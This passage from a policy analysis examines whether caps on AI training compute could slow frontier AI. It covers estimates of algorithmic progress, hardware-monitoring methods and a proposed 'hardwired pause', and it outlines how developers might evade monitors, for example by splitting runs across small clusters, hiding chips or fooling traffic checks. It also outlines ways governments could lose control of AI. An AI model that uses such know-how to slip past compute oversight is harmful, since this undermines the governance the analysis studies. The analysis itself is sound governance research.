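Developers would need more compute to establish that the substitute works in a frontier model. A run at that threshold is about 240,000 times larger than the 3-billion-parameter runs, and HybridNorm collapsed after a far smaller increase. No company would risk billions of dollars of chips on a design that had worked only at small scale, so it would normally test the design at several sizes in between. A regulator who monitored compute would probably miss the first of these tests but could notice the later ones. A cap on the size of experiments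 would therefore have more effect than a ban on any single architecture, and it would probably hinder the search for better designs more than the search for substitutes. A substitute only has to work about as well as the old design, and small trials can often identify designs that do. But they have been poor at predicting which of several good candidates will still be ahead at full size, which a developer has to know to improve on the best existing model.

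## Measurements of how much compute AI research needs

A cap on large training runs limits *C*, the compute that goes into a model. Whether it also limits *A*, the efficiency of the methods, depends on how much compute researchers need to discover better methods and benefit from them.

### How fast methods improve

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to measure algorithmic progress, using image recognition. The target was the score of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network. By 2019 a network could reach that score with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. This figure covers only what AlexNet could already do. It excludes capabilities that no earlier system had with any amount of compute, because there is no earlier figure to compare them with. According to the paper, 44 may therefore be a strong underestimate.

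Researchers mostly use two methods to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given language model capability falls. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI describes both in his February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to show how fast the requirement falls. If the model that reached that level with the least compute used 10^25 FLOP one January and 10^24 the next, progress was tenfold that year. The other method is to fit one equation relating compute, capability and release date to a large set of models. Both methods need estimates of training compute, which companies often keep secret, and tests that stay hard for years, which are rare.

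The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale and gets higher estimates of algorithmic progress. The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted an agreement for a halt. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each capability level among models from 2023 to 2025, then combines the lines in two ways.

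Experiments give lower figures. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side and extrapolated the differences to large models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a more recent paper by Gundlach, estimates how much progress remains when the data and model size stay fixed.

| Estimate | Coverage | Fall in compute per year | Interval or range | Years until a thousandfold fall |
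|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1× | | 9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated later) | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× | 3 |
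| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's own guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 3 |
| MIRI, median line | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | | 1.7 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | Catch-up, next year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 2.3 |

A thousandfold fall in the compute needed would put a frontier-scale project within a small company's reach. This would take less than two years at MIRI's highest rate and about fifteen years at Gundlach's. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that any legal threshold would have to fall at the same pace.

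### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a follower needs to repeat what a leader has already done. Part of the reduction in compute comes from distillation, and the follower's reported training compute usually excludes what was used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

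The trend lines are also noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements kept falling at that rate for a year, they would shrink by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Researchers discard such cases, but each remaining line still depends on a handful of models. Companies also tune models to popular tests, which makes newer models look better than they are.

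Statistical models have a different weakness. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Ho reports the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

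Some estimates also agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, but one concerns the compute needed to train a model and another comes from the prices people pay to run open models.

Ho thinks methods are really becoming around ten times more efficient each year, though he finds this hard to reconcile with the visible changes in the models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two architectures look fairly similar. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few methods that save more compute as models get larger. If he is right, a cap would reduce the gain from those methods.

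### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. These innovations went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or into their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some ideas need many chips for only a short time.

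The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second could repeat them all in about eleven hours. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, required hardware as fast as about fifty H100s but negligible FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of computing exactly the same result, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to check that it still learned.

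Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. Either a limit at GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10^21 FLOP, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. Eight H100s cost about $320,000 and could perform 10^21 operations in a day and a half. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that American chip controls slow it in rival countries.

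The requirements are rising, though. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute behind each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the hardware speed 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap near those levels might start to slow research. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier models used in 2025.

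Barnett notes that his totals are incomplete. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, and later studies that confirm a method at large scale are published elsewhere or not at all. He had no data on methods that closed laboratories kept secret, and he left out post-training. The missing experiments could have used a very large amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

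But the researchers could also have used less compute. They had plenty and little reason to save it, and under a cap they would presumably run smaller trials and abandon weak ideas sooner. A more serious problem for the headline result is that Barnett counts all 36 innovations equally. If the half that used the most compute brought most of the benefit, a cap that blocked only that half would still slow progress considerably.

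### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the components of a small transformer, one at a time, with older versions. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token brought the total to about 76, which left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

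They found much of it by comparing designs at several sizes. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*. If the new design uses compute *C*, the old one needs more compute to match it by a factor that grows as

gain ∝ *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *b* were 30% larger than *a*, the gain would double with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM did grow in this way, from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level it used for 2023, and estimated that moving from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data multiplied that gain by another 3.7. Including the improvements that save the same proportion of compute at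 every size, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

This also complicates the idea of a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. In a series of ever larger models that use only some of their parameters at a time, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone comparing the models with LSTMs would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even if companies were only buying more chips.

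The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues inferred savings at scales about five orders of magnitude beyond their tests. An LSTM with better settings might also have scaled more steeply. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, but the multipliers are much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had allowed for changing exponents and found their effect negligible, using data from real, larger models that differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that scale-dependent gains exist than of how large they are at the frontier.

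### Discovery and benefit under a cap

The transformer took little compute to invent and was most useful to people with very large clusters, which is consistent with both Barnett's findings and Gundlach's. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP, its inventors could have run all their experiments 25 times. They would probably still have noticed the transformer's advantage under that limit, because the advantage was already large in small models.

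An influential 2020 study of how to divide compute recommended devoting too much to model size and too little to data. Its rule and the better one give similar results at the small scales the study tested, and diverge only at larger ones. In this case, by contrast, a strict cap might have left the mistake uncorrected for years. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that, across other methods too, the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Practitioners agree, at least about validation. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

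Researchers under a cap would also gain less from the methods they did find. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have contributed only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware. Although 10^16 FLOP is far below any cap seriously proposed, a regulator who held everybody at a fixed scale should still expect slower progress than the tenfold or sixtyfold rates in the table. Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate may be closer, though better data would add to it.

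Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* stops growing, improving *A* beyond *T* has no effect and capability cannot exceed *T*². They also raise a good objection, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Barnett expects the same. No one has observed the leading laboratories working under a strict cap, so past data cannot show how far they would succeed. A cap might therefore slow the discovery of better methods considerably at first, and less once researchers had adapted.

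### Automated research with limited chips

This evidence comes mostly from research done by people, who are scarce and expensive. If AI systems took over the work, research labour could become plentiful while chips remained limited. A compute cap would then slow research only if the extra labour could not make up for the lost experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics. Let *K* be research compute and *L* research labour. Then

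research effort = (γ*K*^*r* + (1 − γ)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour can largely stand in for compute if σ is above 1, for example through more careful choice of experiments, but not if it is below 1. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort if σ is 0.5, and further labour adds almost nothing. If σ is 2.58, the same increase raises research effort about 330-fold.

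Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. The basic model puts σ at 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour. The other model depends on the number of experiments near frontier size. Those experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute got cheaper, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

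The data cannot show which of the two models is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which is the input their second model needs to measure. The newest economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), sets the issue aside, omitting limits on both training and experimental compute.

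Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour, which is close to asking what would happen if a cap froze compute at its present level. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency, threefold a year, by the growth of research inputs, also about threefold, and get 1. They put the last term at 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research more than about 15% more productive.

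Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9%. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive, after a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun. But the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Ho's tenfold rate, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research inputs may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

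### Laboratories' reports of automation

Other measures also suggest that automation is increasing, but by very different amounts. In a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better research. The company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

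Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the systems, or from employees judging their own work. Those judgments can be wrong. An influential METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. Some outside evidence does suggest a real change. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This measures only programming in one project, so it is weak evidence of whether AI can choose good research questions.

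Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. A limit on the size of training runs would not restrict this use, but a limit on a company's total chips would, because the company would have to divide them between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they propose. Even if labour can replace compute, the company therefore could not expand its automated workforce without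 limit.

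## Technical studies of limits on training compute

A regulator who limits compute has to find chips and data centres, which is much easier than finding an idea or a file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why so many proposals start with compute. Training is detectable because it takes large buildings full of machines that use a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can stop someone from buying them. Compute is quantifiable, so a law can state a limit in FLOP. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

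The chips also come from very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. Chips already sold are harder to find, but Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

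### Thresholds in law

Existing compute thresholds do not stop anyone from training a model. They determine which developers have extra duties:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.
- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
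- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 FLOP, to identify developers who must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The American order also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if their internal connections were fast enough. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting. But the American and European rules relied on developers' own figures, and no government had an independent way to check them.

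A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as companies spend more. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. Raising it would spare developers of ordinary models but make things worse for a regulator concerned mainly with algorithmic progress.

### How a threshold erodes

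Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods divide the requirement by *r* every year. The time until it has fallen by a factor of *k* is

years = ln *k* / ln *r*

The estimates of *r* discussed earlier include 3, 10 and 60. They give very different amounts of time:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
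|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 1 | 2 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A twelve-day run at 10^24 FLOP would need about 1,000 chips. A developer with only 100 chips could finish the same run in just under four months at full speed. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies with harmless projects, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

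*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that accompanies *How to Catch a GPU*, asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. In Barnett's extreme example, control through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. These rates come from years without a cap, though, and might be lower with one.

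The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a broader criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. She suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using other measures of risk alongside compute. Her criticism is a serious problem for a law that uses compute to identify dangerous models, but it matters less for a cap meant to slow the leading companies, because they do use enormous amounts of compute.

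### Gaining capability without a large training run

A model can often give better answers if it runs for longer on each question, an approach called inference scaling. This extra computation does not count towards the model's total training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if progress shifts away from larger pretraining runs, laws designed for those runs could lose their effect just as new methods increase the risk.

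A government could also monitor inference. Barnett thinks this might become necessary, but adds that if dangerous amounts of inference require a lot of compute, they may be feasible only in large clusters that inspectors already watch. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments combine three controls: training thresholds, restrictions on who can run which queries and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all three would be harder than evading one, but somebody who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids the last two.

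Existing models also make limits on training compute harder to apply. A developer can use a small amount of new compute to adjust a model that someone else trained, or can train a smaller model on that model's outputs (distillation). California's law counts the compute for later adjustments together with the compute for the original training. Distillation is harder to count because the new model may contain none of the old one's parameters.

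Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could then run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a company that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a foreign government.

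Developers could also use distributed training to evade monitoring, by spreading a forbidden run across several clusters that are each too small to be monitored. According to Barnett, governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving that job to intelligence agencies. He concedes that skilled adversaries might fool the internet providers, and that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive.

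### What monitors could see

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The records that cloud companies keep for billing are among the readiest. They show what chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the machines are connected. A regulator could use these records now, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but not, by itself, whether the cluster is training an AI model or simulating the climate, and no published study gives a rate of false alarms.

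Software can also recognise training from patterns in power, memory and network use. Such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. If they were wrong 5% of the time about both training and other work, and 10 of every 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, they would flag nine or ten of those runs along with about 50 legitimate jobs. An inspector with full access to a data centre could identify the false alarms, but a rival government with limited access would find this harder. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on people who disguise their work.

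The most direct solution is a meter inside the chip. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across less than 1% of the chip's total area, each using up part of a licensed allowance as the chip worked. But on-chip meters still have no working prototypes, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips had them. Even the shortest schedule takes five and a half years. If methods improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 420-fold in that time.

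Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to withstand every attack if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. This standard is more realistic, but it requires governments to let the inspectors in.

### How governments could lose control

*The Closing Window* examines what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. Barnett starts from a regime based on an international agreement drafted by MIRI, where he works. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and ensure that new chips went only there. They would also verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, which would make the regime much less costly. The regime would also restrict some research, because Barnett doubts that it could otherwise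 hold back progress for more than a few months.

He identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime, and rates how easily they could undo each one:

| Barnett's rating | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and inference scaling; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of autonomous models |
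| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; advances in distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgments. He counts subversion of monitoring, in the last row, as reversible because states could fall back on switching off their chips and letting foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. But that would end the economic benefit of running AI, and it might come too late, since Barnett also says that subverted monitoring could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, the outcome in the first row.

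Smuggling, stockpiling and secrecy around military data centres could leave governments unable to find some chips. Barnett thinks governments might be able to manage a few countries outside the regime through diplomatic or economic pressure, but might not be able to manage a large hidden stock of chips. He recommends requiring new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and having small buyers rent computing through the cloud instead of owning chips. He would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These measures would not halt AI development by themselves, and they would also be useful to a government that only wanted to slow or steer it.

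Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a model that could start dangerous automated research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The uncertainty supports this, since mistakes may be permanent, but it also means he cannot say how much monitoring would be enough.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The pause would be temporary but might last ten years. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the paper in an interview with Nautilus and summarised it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

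To answer a question, a chip only has to run a model forwards. To train the model, it must also work backwards from the errors on examples to find how each parameter should change, and then change the parameters. An inference-only chip would specialise in running models forwards and restrict the additional operations that training requires. Designers could also make it run only approved models. People could still use AI as they do now, but even an automated researcher could not practically train its successor on such chips.

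The strictest version builds a single model permanently into the chip's circuits. Taalas, a Toronto company, has made such a chip, the HC1, which contains a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though there was no independent test. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 of these chips. The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments might be able to restrict both without stopping production of similar chips.

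At present, a chip of this kind loses much of its value when a better model comes out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in Mint that a pause would remove this disadvantage. A more flexible chip that could run many models but train none would take longer to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a highly constrained inference-only accelerator for transformers as a project for future research, though its purpose there is to protect model weights from theft.

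Existing chips would remain a problem until new ones replaced them. Governments would have to register the great majority of them and verify that their owners were not using them for training. Fithian told Nautilus that expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail because companies claim tax deductions for it. Supply would be easier to control because ASML's chipmaking machines contain mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

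The researchers expect a long pause mainly because anyone who cheated would have to do so on a large scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. According to the summary in Mint, inspectors may never find one person training a small model on one computer. To go well beyond Astra, however, an evader would have to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else.

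This argument is strong at the start of a pause and gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose inspectors could reliably find any cluster of 1,000 chips. Once the compute needed for a model like Astra had fallen a hundredfold, a hidden project could train one on fewer than 1,000 chips. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the hundredfold drop would take about four years. For the pause to last ten years, the requirement could fall no faster than about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach's estimate is that low, but it leaves out any gains from better data. If only models needing ten times as much compute as Astra were dangerous, the pause could last ten years even at a twofold yearly rate.

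A decade is therefore plausible only if the pause also slows the search for better methods, or if inspectors can find much smaller clusters. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate of "a decade or more" depends on how fast training efficiency improves. They also suggest scientific preserves, where scientists could use training-capable chips openly under international supervision. These would allow some useful research to continue, but work there might also produce more efficient methods.

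Existing chips could make an agreement unstable sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop advancing their models, but compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it did so after two years. The other side therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so both have to pay for more monitoring. In the main example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

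These dates depend on a scenario's assumptions, and Gan presents them as illustrative, so they matter less than the mechanism behind them. A hardwired pause would weaken that mechanism by stopping the growth of training-capable hardware, so Gan's results may be too pessimistic for this proposal. But more efficient methods would shorten the time to catch up in much the same way as extra chips.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require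 an international agreement.

The hardwired proposal avoids much of Amodei's first objection because Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday told Nautilus that political will might be the hardest part. He thinks the United States could pause alone for a while but would need China to join for the full ten years. The summary in Mint adds that leaders may lack patience, that governments may not count existing chips well enough, and that companies with the best approved models could become monopolists.

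### American chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain performance limits and of equipment for making them. It revised the rules in October 2023. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who attributes the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Because the controls restricted China but not the United States, researchers can treat them as a natural experiment.

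However, the restrictions changed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The American government blocked its sale to China and then let sales resume in 2025, as Phenomenal World (2025) describes. The H20 was very useful for inference, though it was not among the best chips overall. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the controls had focused on training just as inference was becoming central to AI progress.

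Some restricted chips reached China anyway. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes concern in Washington about diversion through third countries, and Chinese companies could also rent computing abroad. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so they are difficult to count. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They think governments could introduce all of these checks within about a year. Until such checks exist, researchers cannot know precisely how much the restrictions limited Chinese companies.

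Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Those figures compare public release dates. The article adds two months to the estimated lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. A lead of about nine months is still short if a rule is meant to hold back a rival for years.

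ChinaTalk also reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has analyzed why the lag is not longer. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP calculates from past trends that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months by distilling American models, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes. This agreement is fairly weak evidence for IFP's explanation, because IFP had little data on how much distillation helps.

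Chinese companies might also have compensated by finding more efficient methods. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and adopt Chinese improvements too. Whichever explanation is right, the compute gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls. American companies might have bought far more chips than Chinese ones under any rules, and they may have had other advantages, such as more experienced researchers. Isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

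The controls may also have helped American companies directly. CNAS (2026) argues that manufacturing capacity is increasingly limiting the supply of chips, so each chip that goes to China is one fewer for American developers. If so, the controls may have widened the gap partly by speeding up the leaders, and the lag would overstate how much they slowed Chinese progress. Distillation could make the lag understate that effect, because it lets Chinese companies regain ground they might otherwise have lost to the controls.

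Under the export controls, Chinese companies could keep copying new American models only because American companies kept making them. A cap that applied to everyone would limit the American companies too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a domestic American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on American companies' compute or methods to shrink their lead, but probably not to eliminate it.

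## Studies of limits on training data

A cap on compute leaves developers free to train on better data, so Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict data as well as compute and algorithms. But data is as easy to copy as algorithms and trained models, so it is much harder to count and confine than chips. Much of the useful data is already public, and trained models can generate more.

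How much a regulator can do depends on the kind of data. General text, such as web pages and books, makes up most of a language model's pretraining data, and developers already have copies of it. Specialised scientific data is easier to control because somebody has to produce it in a laboratory. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report from the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Whoever pays for an experiment could restrict its results before anyone else has them.

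Synthetic data is material that models generate for training other models, and its supply depends mainly on compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs task environments, such as a broken program with the tests that a repair must pass. The model produces its own examples as it works, so an inspector has no finished dataset to count beforehand. A company can keep the environments secret, and Scher suggests doing so with the best ones.

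### Removing a subject before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject when its training data leaves that subject out, even after someone tries to add the knowledge later. They measured this with fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

The team first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter then discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and put back about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

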